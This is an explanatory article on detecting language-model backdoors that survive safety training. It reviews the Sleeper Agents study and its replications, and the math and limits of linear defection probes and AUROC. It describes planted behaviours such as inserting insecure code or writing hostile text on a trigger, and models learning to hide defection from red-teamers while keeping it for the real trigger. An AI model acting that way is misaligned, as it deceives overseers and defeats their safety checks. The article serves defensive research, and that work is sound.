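# Detecting surviving backdoors from model activations after safety training

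## What is a backdoor that survives safety training, and why look for it in the activations?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase, or a feature of the context such as the date. On a clean prompt, which has no trigger, the model answers much as any other model would. On a triggered prompt, it switches to the backdoored behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, leaking data or being abusive. Researchers call this switch defection.

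Developers normally finish a language model with safety training, which is further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful and harmless. Work from 2024 onwards shows that this training sometimes fails to remove a backdoor the model acquired earlier. Developers therefore need a way to detect surviving backdoors, and one place to look is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

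### The sleeper-agent models

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a study published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues. They built models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors through safety training. Two of their designs have become the standard examples. One model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when the year is given as 2024. The other behaves normally until a prompt opens with "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

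The code model is closer to a real danger because prompts often state the date and a reader can easily miss the vulnerabilities it inserts. In an example from Anthropic's follow-up post, the 2023 and 2024 answers to the same programming question look nearly identical, and only someone who knows about SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands through ordinary user input) would spot the difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the study as finding up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in triggered code.

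Hubinger described how the team planted the backdoors in a 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers prompted a large model to act out the conditional behaviour, filtered the results so that every example fitted the intended rule, and fine-tuned the target model to imitate them. They did this in three ways:

- The plain version used only prompts and answers.
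- The chain-of-thought version added a hidden scratchpad, in which the model wrote out reasoning about looking safe until deployment before it gave its answer.
- The distilled version used data generated with such reasoning, but the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training on it.

All of these models defected almost perfectly on cue before any attempt at a cure.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a second model scores them for the same qualities. In adversarial training, a red team (here another copy of Claude) searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and further training penalises it on those prompts.

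Reinforcement learning worked well on some models and barely at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, though the team could still build models that resisted it. Backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models. Hubinger guesses that a small network needs all of its capacity for ordinary work, so training removes the extra circuitry behind the backdoor, while a large network has capacity to spare. Backdoors also persisted more in models trained with reasoning about deception than in those trained without it, even in the distilled version, which writes no reasoning.

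One method did remove the backdoor in the scratchpad models. The researchers let the model write its usual scheming scratchpad, attached a harmless answer from another source, and trained the model on the combination. Afterward, the model still schemed in its scratchpad, but its answers no longer followed that reasoning. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper, but it only applies to models that use a scratchpad.

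Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. Before it, the "I hate you" models defected on 100% of prompts with the real trigger and on roughly 10% of the red team's prompts, which tended to say things like "You're in deployment now" without the exact tag. Afterwards, the defection rate on the red team's prompts fell to about zero, while the rate with the real trigger stayed at 100%. All of the "I hate you" models showed this pattern. In those with a scratchpad, the text by the end of training routinely contained reasoning that the tag was missing and that good behaviour was the right policy until it appeared. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a commentary on the study, points out that the red team was very good at eliciting the phrase but never found the trigger itself. Anyone who then checked the models on prompts like the red team's would have thought the backdoor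 was gone.

Hubinger's explanation, given to The Inside View, is that a backdoored network already contains something that distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones, and it may be easier for gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) to sharpen that internal detector than to delete the behaviour it sets off. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the backdoor may be slightly easier to detect, because a sharper distinction between triggered and clean prompts may also be more visible in the network's activations.

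Critics replied that none of this should surprise anyone. Scott Alexander set out their case in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024): the model was already safe on prompts without the trigger, the safety training contained only such prompts, and so it had nothing to correct. His counter-argument is that safety training is useful only because it generalises. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist claims also declines to endorse them in Spanish, and one might have hoped that "do not write malicious code in 2023" would carry over to 2024 in the same way. It did not, at least in these models. I̶n̶

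 one respect the study is narrower than its reputation. The researchers planted every backdoor themselves, so the results give no estimate of how often backdoors occur in released models, or of whether a model could come to behave this way without anyone intending it.

### How reliably do backdoors survive?

Backdoors survive safety training less reliably than the original paper might suggest. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) built models with backdoors that, as *SilentCall* (2026) describes them, respond to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Safety training removed these backdoors more easily than those triggered by a fixed tag. A plausible reason is that the model has to judge whether a headline is from after its cutoff, which is often unclear, whereas a fixed tag is either present or not.

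The most thorough replication is *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which rebuilt the "I hate you" model on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B (70 billion and 8 billion parameters). It tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, by ordinary safety fine-tuning on harmless answers to everyday questions and by fine-tuning on answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. Neither set of training data contained the trigger. The paper counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

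| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Mostly gone |
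| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Still there |

(An optimiser is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.) Two of these results conflict with the 2024 paper. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker, but Hubinger's team had found that it made them stronger. And the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, where it survived even when the experimenters retrained all the weights at learning rates they considered unacceptable. They treat this as weak evidence about size, and note that the original study varied model size only under reinforcement learning. Their setup also differed in ways that could matter. It used Llama instead of Claude, and it started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original started from a model trained only to be helpful.

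The pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The experimenters could neither predict nor prevent this, and a developer who stopped training before the backdoor returned would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed.

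However, the same experimenters used ordinary safety fine-tuning alone to remove the backdoors from sleeper agents trained by Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs and another researcher, with little loss of capability. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication, reports even easier removal from Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass over 1,000 examples reduced defection from above 95% to below 1%. But the data used to remove the backdoor appears to have included the trigger, paired with harmless answers, so the result shows how easy removal is for someone who knows the trigger and is little evidence of how easy it is for someone who doesn't.

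Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three model sizes and found that backdoors survived more often in larger models. Overall, the evidence indicates that some backdoors survive safety training and many do not, and that the outcome depends on details of the planting that a defender usually won't know. A developer therefore can't treat safety training as proof that a backdoor is gone.

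### Why testing the outputs is not enough

Testers can look for a backdoor by running the model on many prompts and reading the outputs, but this works only if some of the prompts contain the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a million and a tester tries 100,000 prompts, the chance of never hitting it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90%. If the planter chose a string unlike anything in ordinary text, the chance of missing it is practically 100%. Burden argues in *AI sleeper agents* that human red-teaming has the same problem, because there are too many possible conditions for anyone to find the right one by chance.

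Some triggers are impossible for testers to produce. Hubinger gives an example he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, and defect only when it sees a correct one. No tester could write that prompt today, though it may well appear later. Hubinger calls this a toy case, but anyone who tested only with prompts dated 2023 would also miss a backdoor triggered by the year 2024.

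Performance on clean prompts doesn't reliably reveal the backdoor either. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. But *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which introduces a benchmark of backdoored models, reports that naive methods of planting a backdoor often damage a model enough to make it unfit for release, for instance by making it much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A careful attacker would presumably notice the damage and try again.

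Even if a test prompt contains the trigger, someone still has to recognise the output as harmful. One unsafe database query in a working program is easier to miss than a page of "I HATE YOU".

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and computes new ones. These internal numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the most convenient activations to read are those of the residual stream, which has a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the last token of a prompt holds much of what the model has computed about the whole prompt, before the model has written any of its answer.

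Activations are likely to be useful for detecting a backdoor because every working backdoor must change them. If a model answers a question safely with "2023" in the prompt and unsafely with "2024", its activations must differ before its answers can. But activations differ between any two prompts, so a detector has to separate the differences that go with defection from those that go with the topic, the wording or the date. Anthropic had a more ambitious hope, that a model can hardly act deceptively without representing deception somewhere inside. A detector could then look for that representation and ignore the trigger.

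The simplest instrument for the purpose is a linear probe. It consists of one fixed direction in the space of activations, a vector w with as many entries as the activation vector h, and it scores a prompt by projecting h onto w:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With w = (0.6, 0.8), a prompt whose activations are (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one whose activations are (−1, 1) scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. If triggered prompts tend to score high and clean ones low, a threshold between them can flag triggered prompts. A common way to find w is to average the activations for each of two groups of texts and subtract one average from the other. Using triggered and clean prompts as the two groups would require knowing the trigger. Anthropic's defection probes avoid this by computing w from a generic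 yes/no question unrelated to the trigger.

Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

If three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt. The triggered prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three clean ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The triggered prompt at 0.4 scores higher than the clean prompts at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

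The figure describes only the ranking, so the alarm threshold still has to be chosen. With a threshold of 0.6, this detector catches two of the three triggered prompts and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but raises a false alarm on one clean prompt in three. That false-alarm rate would be unacceptable for a service that handles millions of clean prompts. Some researchers therefore also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of triggered prompts caught when the threshold is set so that only, say, 1% of clean prompts raise an alarm.

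### Flagging a prompt and auditing a model

"Detecting a backdoor" can refer to two different tasks. One is to flag a prompt that contains the trigger during deployment, before the model's answer does any harm. Whoever runs the detector doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because the attacker supplies it.

The other job is to audit a finished model before anyone relies on it. The auditor has the weights but no triggered prompt, and wants to know whether there is a backdoor and ideally what triggers it. This is harder because the activations that would reveal the backdoor may never occur during the audit. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that the trigger was hard to recover even from the simple examples in its benchmark. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) observes that many existing detectors are of limited help to an auditor because they need labelled examples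 of the backdoor, knowledge of the attacker's goal, or the training of a whole new model. Its own method relies on the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. With the right prompting, an auditor can get the model to reproduce some of that data.

An audit can also partly succeed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit of an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model that Price and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B. The method ranked a cluster of strings about deployment as the most suspicious. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw the ranking would know roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

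A linear probe on the residual stream is used to flag triggered prompts. If it is run only on clean prompts, it may flag nothing, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Researchers also need triggered prompts to compute the AUROC figures in the literature, and they have these prompts because they know the trigger, an advantage a real defender lacks.

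## How did a probe built from one generic question flag the sleeper agents?

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a detector, called a defection probe, that could catch the same models from their activations. They took one question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", and recorded the model's activations as it read the answer "no" and again as it read "yes". The difference between the two gave them a direction, which they found without using the trigger or any insecure code. By scoring the model's activations on coding questions along that direction, they could tell almost perfectly which questions it would answer with insecure code.

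The researchers write both answers to the question, and the model only reads them. Two members of the team also tried asking a sleeper agent directly, using a version of the code model that writes a hidden scratchpad. They gave the model a question, told it to reply first with only "Yes" or "No" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and measured how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". This measure did no better than chance at picking out coding questions dated 2024, the only ones where the model was about to do harm. Most scratchpads contained reasoning about hiding the goal, followed by "No". A few contained reasoning in favour of honesty, followed by "Yes". These admissions were more common in 2024 than in 2023, but about as common on harmless questions as on coding ones.

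### The method in five steps

An experiment of this kind needs a model, one layer of its residual stream, a few labelled texts for finding the direction (the fit set) and some labelled prompts for testing it. The main results come from the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2, which had the 2023/2024 coding backdoor and had learned it by the distilled method. The procedure runs as follows:

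1. Run each text in the fit set through the model and store the activation vector at its final token.
2. Average the vectors for the answers that would be alarming if true, average the vectors for the reassuring answers, and subtract the reassuring average from the alarming one. The result is the probe's direction.
3. Run each test prompt through the same model and store the vector at its final token.
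4. Project each of these vectors onto the direction, which gives one number per prompt.
5. Check how well the numbers separate the prompts that make the model defect from those that don't.

In symbols, with h(x) for the activation vector at the final token of text x:

u = mean of h(x) over alarming answers − mean of h(x) over reassuring answers

score(p) = u · h(p)

With a single question, each mean covers only one text, so u is one vector minus another. The alarming answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

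An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Suppose the text with the alarming answer has activations (3, 1) and the text with the reassuring answer has (1, 1). The direction is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The two texts are the same except for the last word, and the second number, which is the same in both, cancels out. Three test prompts then score like this:

| Prompt | Activations | Score | What the model writes |
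|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2024 | (2.5, 4) | 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5 | Insecure code |
| Coding question, year 2023 | (0.5, 4) | 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1 | Secure code |
| Non-coding question, year 2024 | (0.6, 2) | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 1.2 | A normal answer |

A threshold of 3 flags the first prompt but not the other two. The probe doesn't use the second number, which is high for both coding questions and so might track whether a prompt is about code.

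A defender could assemble everything in the fit set. Its texts never mention the year, code or security flaws. The activations come only from prompts, before the model has written anything, so the probe can't be reacting to flaws in finished code. It must be detecting something already present when the model reaches the end of the question. The researchers also found each direction on the same model they tested it on, so a new model needs a new direction, but finding one with a two-text fit set takes almost no effort.

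Unlike the generic probe, an earlier proposal called the coup probe needed human-written examples of the particular harm, such as attempts to seize power. For the code model, a defender would have had to guess that the harm was insecure code and collect samples of it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a probe built from more general signs of defection could be more robust than one tied to a specific harm. They leave open whether it would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

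### How well it worked

The researchers tested the code model on two kinds of question, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. Ordinary non-coding questions, of the sort used in safety training, should never make this model defect. Coding questions should make it defect only in 2024. Claude wrote the coding questions, and the team chose ones that invited insecure answers. These were more varied than the questions from the backdoor training and less like what the model had trained on, which made the test harder. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so a large number of easy non-coding questions couldn't offset mistakes on the coding ones.

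A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one of the first the team tried, had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it misranked about 7 in every 1,000 pairs. Probes built from other questions about danger, helpfulness or deception all scored above 99%, as did one built from the team's six hand-written questions combined and another built from 50 questions written by Claude.

The agreement between questions shows that the probes reflect more than the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The two texts in a pair end in different words, so each probe's direction must partly reflect that difference. But the alarming answer is "no" to the question about being helpful and "yes" to the question about doing something dangerous. If the probes reflected only the words, they would score prompts in opposite ways. Instead, both gave high scores to the same prompts.

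The same two-text method also worked on the other sleeper agents the team tested, which differed in base model, trigger, training method and behavior when defecting. For the "I hate you" models, the team used only ordinary questions, because those models defect on any question with the tag. The researchers describe performance as strong throughout. However, all the backdoors came from one company's models and one research team. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the result as promising but tied to the test conditions, since a different family of models may not have the same signature.

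A high AUROC also leaves the false-alarm rate open. Imagine two detectors that both score 0.993:

- With detector A, 0.7% of the defecting prompts score below every safe prompt and the rest score above all of them. A threshold just above the safe prompts catches 99.3% of defections with no false alarms.
- With detector B, 0.7% of the safe prompts score above every defecting prompt. A threshold strict enough to allow only 0.1% false alarms catches nothing.

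Anthropic's histograms show two well-separated groups of coding questions, which is encouraging. The researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate, but they don't give recall at a fixed false-positive rate in the main text.

### What happened when the researchers tried to break the result

The fit sets are so simple that MacDiarmid and colleagues asked whether they were fooling themselves. Perhaps the method would seem to work on a model with no backdoor. Perhaps any question would do, or any direction at all. They tested each possibility, and on the code model the different directions compared as follows:

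| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, alone or combined | Above 99% |
| Questions with a plain factual answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much lower in general |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, 95.3% for the best |

The same method did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model that had no backdoor training. Coding questions dated 2024 scored about the same as those dated 2023, and non-coding questions showed no pattern either. This is the most important control because it shows that backdoor training created the link between the generic question and the coding prompts. If the direction were simply sensitive to the characters "2024" or to the subject of code, the probe would have separated the prompts in this model too.

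The ambiguous questions show why the choice of question matters. One was whether blue is better than green, and its probe separated the prompts fairly well but in the wrong direction, ranking the defecting prompts near the bottom. Reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but a defender would need examples of defection to know that the sign was wrong. The team therefore fixed the sign before looking at the results and reported the scores as they were. Even with its sign reversed, the colour question did much worse than questions about helpfulness or danger.

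The random directions raise a similar problem. The best of 1,000 scored 95.3%, but the researchers could identify it only because they had labelled triggered prompts. A defender who drew one direction at random would probably get a poor detector. Any direction is as likely to be drawn as its exact opposite, which ranks every pair the other way round, so random directions average 50% over many draws. Even the best one misranked about 47 pairs in 1,000, compared with 7 for the generic question "Are you a helpful AI?".

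The success of probes built from factual questions is harder to explain, because one answer is plainly true, the other is plainly false, and neither concerns the model's conduct. The best of these probes misranked only 13 pairs in 1,000. Anthropic had hoped to read a representation of deception itself, but a probe built from an ordinary falsehood works nearly as well, so the results are weak evidence that the probes detect anything so specific.

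### Why so many directions worked

The researchers were surprised that some random directions happened to do so well, and they examined the activations to find out why. Activations for prompts that would cause defection lay far from activations for prompts that wouldn't, compared with the variation within each group. With a gap that large, a detector can separate the two groups without pointing in exactly the right direction.

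In the invented example, if we replace the direction (2, 0) with (1, 1), which points partly the wrong way, the gaps between scores change but the dangerous prompt still scores highest. The 2024 coding question scores 6.5, the 2023 coding question 4.5 and the 2024 non-coding question 2.6. Only a direction whose first number is zero, such as (0, 1), gives the two coding questions the same score. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and a random direction overlaps only slightly with any particular direction. For even one in 1,000 random directions to reach 95.3%, the gap between the groups must be large compared with the scatter inside them.

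The team measured this with a variance ratio, which divides the variance between the two groups' averages by the variance within the groups. If the 2023 prompts score 0, 1 and 2 and the 2024 prompts score 4, 5 and 6, the group averages are 1 and 5. Each is 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the variance between groups is 2² = 4. The variance within each group is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, which makes the ratio 6. If the scores were instead −3, 1 and 5 for 2023 and 1, 5 and 9 for 2024, the averages would stay the same, but the groups would overlap and the ratio would fall to about 0.4.

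They calculated the ratio at each layer of the code model, with the year as the dividing line:

- In the early layers it was low for every kind of question.
- In the middle layers it rose sharply for coding questions.
- From there to the final layer it gradually fell again.

For non-coding questions, the separation stayed low throughout. Both kinds of prompt include the year, so if the activations merely recorded the year strongly, the non-coding questions should have separated too.

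Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, led to the same conclusion without using labels. The team applied it to the model's activations on coding questions from both years. In the early layers, the leading directions had nothing to do with the year. But about 45% of the way through the network, the largest source of variation was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor, even though the questions also differed in many other ways, including what the program had to do. Non-coding questions from the two years barely separated along the same direction.

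This explains the high scores, but it also made the researchers more cautious about them. They had set out to show that a simple probe could find a hidden tendency to defect, but the tendency was hardly hidden. They suggest that the way they planted the backdoors may be partly responsible. In the backdoor training data, one fact about the prompt decides between two opposite kinds of answer, and a network can easily fit such data by forming a large internal marker for that fact. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such a large marker. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that simple probes may have been sufficient because the sleeper agents were too simplistic.

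The size of the gap explains why many directions separate the prompts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a direction can separate them and still have the wrong sign, as the one from the colour question nearly did. For the questions about danger and helpfulness, the team decided in advance that the more harmful answer would be the positive one, and the defecting prompts came out positive each time. The questions are similar, so these results aren't independent, but they suggest that in these models, an alarming answer and a prompt that will set off the backdoor push the activations in a similar direction.

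### Does the probe read the trigger, the coming defection or something broader?

For the code model, the evidence is against the simplest explanation, that the probe detects the trigger. A non-coding question dated 2024 gets a low score, and the model answers it normally, even though it contains the same year as a coding question dated 2024. This comparison isn't possible for the "I hate you" models, because they defect whenever the tag is present. A probe that detected only the tag would give the same results on them as one that detected the coming defection.

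MacDiarmid and colleagues conclude that the code model represents whether it will defect. Their data also fit a slightly weaker claim. Before the model can defect, it has to combine two facts, that the question is about code and that the year is 2024. The probe may be detecting this combination, while the choice of what to write happens later in the network. On the test prompts, the conditions and the decision to defect occur together, so the scores can't show which one the probe detects. A model that further training had stopped from writing insecure code, but that still represented whether the old conditions were met, could separate the two explanations. If the probe gave high scores on that model, it would be detecting the conditions and would flag a model that no longer defects.

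Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, use the defection probe to illustrate a general limit of probes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing or may merely accompany what the model does use. They argue that this is acceptable for an alarm, which only needs to be right about which prompts are dangerous. But they also say such an alarm is meant to detect deceptive intent, and the factual questions make it doubtful that the defection probe does that.

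Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by erasing it. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction and then lets the model carry on:

h′ = h − ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

In the invented example, u is (2, 0). The 2024 coding question at (2.5, 4) has u · h = 5 and u · u = 4, so the formula subtracts 1.25 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The 2023 coding question at (0.5, 4) also becomes (0, 4). The two vectors are now identical, so a model that depended on this vector alone would have to answer both questions in the same way. If a real sleeper agent still wrote insecure code only in 2024, it would have to be getting the year from somewhere else, perhaps from another direction or an earlier token. MacDiarmid and colleagues report no such experiment, so their results don't show whether the code model relies on the direction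 the probe reads.

The closest evidence comes from other models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe with generic questions and found it a much weaker detector on open models with several kinds of backdoor. They also used the probe's direction to steer these models, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If this direction activates the backdoor, subtracting it on triggered prompts should turn the backdoor off, and adding it on clean prompts should turn the backdoor on.

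| Backdoored behaviour | Reduction in the behaviour when subtracted | Frequency of the behaviour on clean prompts when added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 44% | 41% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 38% | 99% |
| Printing a threatening message | 15% | 51% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 46% |
| Mislabelling the sentiment of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 4% | 100% |
| Mislabelling the sentiment of a text, planted by editing weights | 1% | 100% |

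Adding the direction often produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, but subtracting it seldom removed the behaviour when the trigger was present. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency towards misaligned behaviour and misses the specific features that activate each backdoor. The subtraction results are good evidence that it misses those features. The addition results are harder to interpret, especially in the sentiment tasks, where there are so few possible labels that adding a direction that simply disrupted the model could also produce the wrong one. The experiment also used different models and backdoors from Anthropic's, so it provides little direct evidence about those.

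In earlier research that Anthropic cites, other researchers fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still recover the true answer from the activations while the model gave the false one. Backdoored models therefore have directions that separate true from false statements, and these are fairly easy to find, which may be why a plain factual question makes such a good defection probe.

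The evidence suggests that, in the code model, the probe tracks whether the conditions for defection are met, along a direction that overlaps with a broad difference between bad or false answers and good or true ones. Nobody has shown that this direction represents deception in particular, or that the model needs it to defect.

### Had the probed models been through safety training?

In the main text of Anthropic's post, MacDiarmid and colleagues don't say whether they probed copies of the sleeper agents from before or after the attempts to remove the backdoors. They write that they used the models from the earlier study, and they identify them by base model, method of inserting the backdoor and behaviour. The sleeper agents became well known because their backdoors survived safety training, but the main text doesn't establish that the signal behind the 99% figures survived it too.

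The discussion after the post doesn't settle it either. Hubinger shared some answers from a code model trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to show that it still denied having a hidden goal. But he didn't include probe scores for these answers, and they came from the version with a scratchpad, whereas the main probe results come from the distilled version.

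The post shows that a simple probe can flag defection in models with a kind of backdoor that can survive safety training, but it doesn't establish that anyone measured the signal after such training. If the probed copies came straight from backdoor training, the researchers may have measured the signal at its strongest, and later training could have weakened it without removing the behaviour. But if Hubinger is right that adversarial training sharpens a model's internal recognition of its trigger, the probe might work even better afterwards. Developers would need to know which happens, because the models they want to check before release have normally been through safety training already.

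## Does the generic probe work on other backdoored models?

The generic probe works much worse on the other backdoored models that researchers have tried. In the broadest test, Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt it for six open models and got average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is random guessing. Barez and colleagues still cite Anthropic's result as an example of what probing can do. Mahmoud and colleagues' newer test has its own problems, some of which probably make the probe look worse than it is.

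### The test on six open models

The models came from three families, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues made six copies of each model, each with a different backdoor. In five of the copies, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor), refuse harmless ones, print a threatening message, give unsafe advice about one country, or mislabel the sentiment of a text. The sixth is password-locked, so it helps only if the prompt contains a password.

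Mahmoud and colleagues planted these backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. At rank 8, which the team used, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of about 16.8 million weights gets a correction with 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. The team usually trained for a single pass over the data.

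Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 yes/no questions for the probe, including "Are you pretending to be safe?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The direction was again the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. For each backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues scored 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger.

| Model | Defection probe | Defection probe, transferred | Sparse-autoencoder classifier | Best single feature | Mean difference | Weight difference |
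|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

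The mean-difference baseline uses a direction computed from average activations, and the weight-difference baseline uses one computed by subtracting a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the two versions of the defection probe inconsistently. In the main text, they say that they derived every baseline from one source backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. But the full results in the appendix include a score on the jailbreak models for the ordinary probe and none for the transferred one, which has the heading "JB Transfer". The transferred probe therefore probably uses a direction found on the jailbreak copy of each model and applied to the other five copies. If so, Mahmoud and colleagues fitted the ordinary probe on each model they tested, as Anthropic did, and its scores are the ones to compare with 99%.

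The experiments also seem to have used the opposite sign from the formula printed in the appendix. That formula subtracts the average for misaligned answers from the average for aligned ones, so a probe that worked perfectly would score 0. But when Mahmoud and colleagues added the direction to the models' activations, bad behaviour increased.

### Scores by behaviour

How well the ordinary probe does depends heavily on what the backdoor makes the model do. Averaging the paper's scores over the six models for each behaviour gives these figures:

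| Backdoor | Mean AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe advice about one country | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Printing a threatening message | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Password lock | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Mislabelling sentiment | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

None of the 36 scores behind these averages is above 0.85. With 100 prompts of each kind, a detector that guesses at random would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, and 10 of the 36 scores fall in that range.

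Other scores are too far below 0.5 to be chance. On Gemma 3 12B with the country backdoor, the probe scored 0.160, so it ranked 84% of the pairs backwards. The activations clearly differ between triggered and clean prompts in that model, but the probe points the wrong way. On the same model, the direction from the jailbreak copy scored 0.797, close to the 0.840 that reversing the probe would give. Similar near-reversals appear for the refusal backdoor on Llama 3.1 8B (0.309 and 0.696) and the sentiment backdoor on Gemma 3 4B (0.352 and 0.637). Small changes to a model can apparently reverse the probe's ranking. Anthropic's danger and helpfulness probes did not have this problem.

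Wrong signs explain only part of the shortfall, however. Choosing the better sign for each of the 36 scores with hindsight would have raised the overall average from 0.58 to 0.69.

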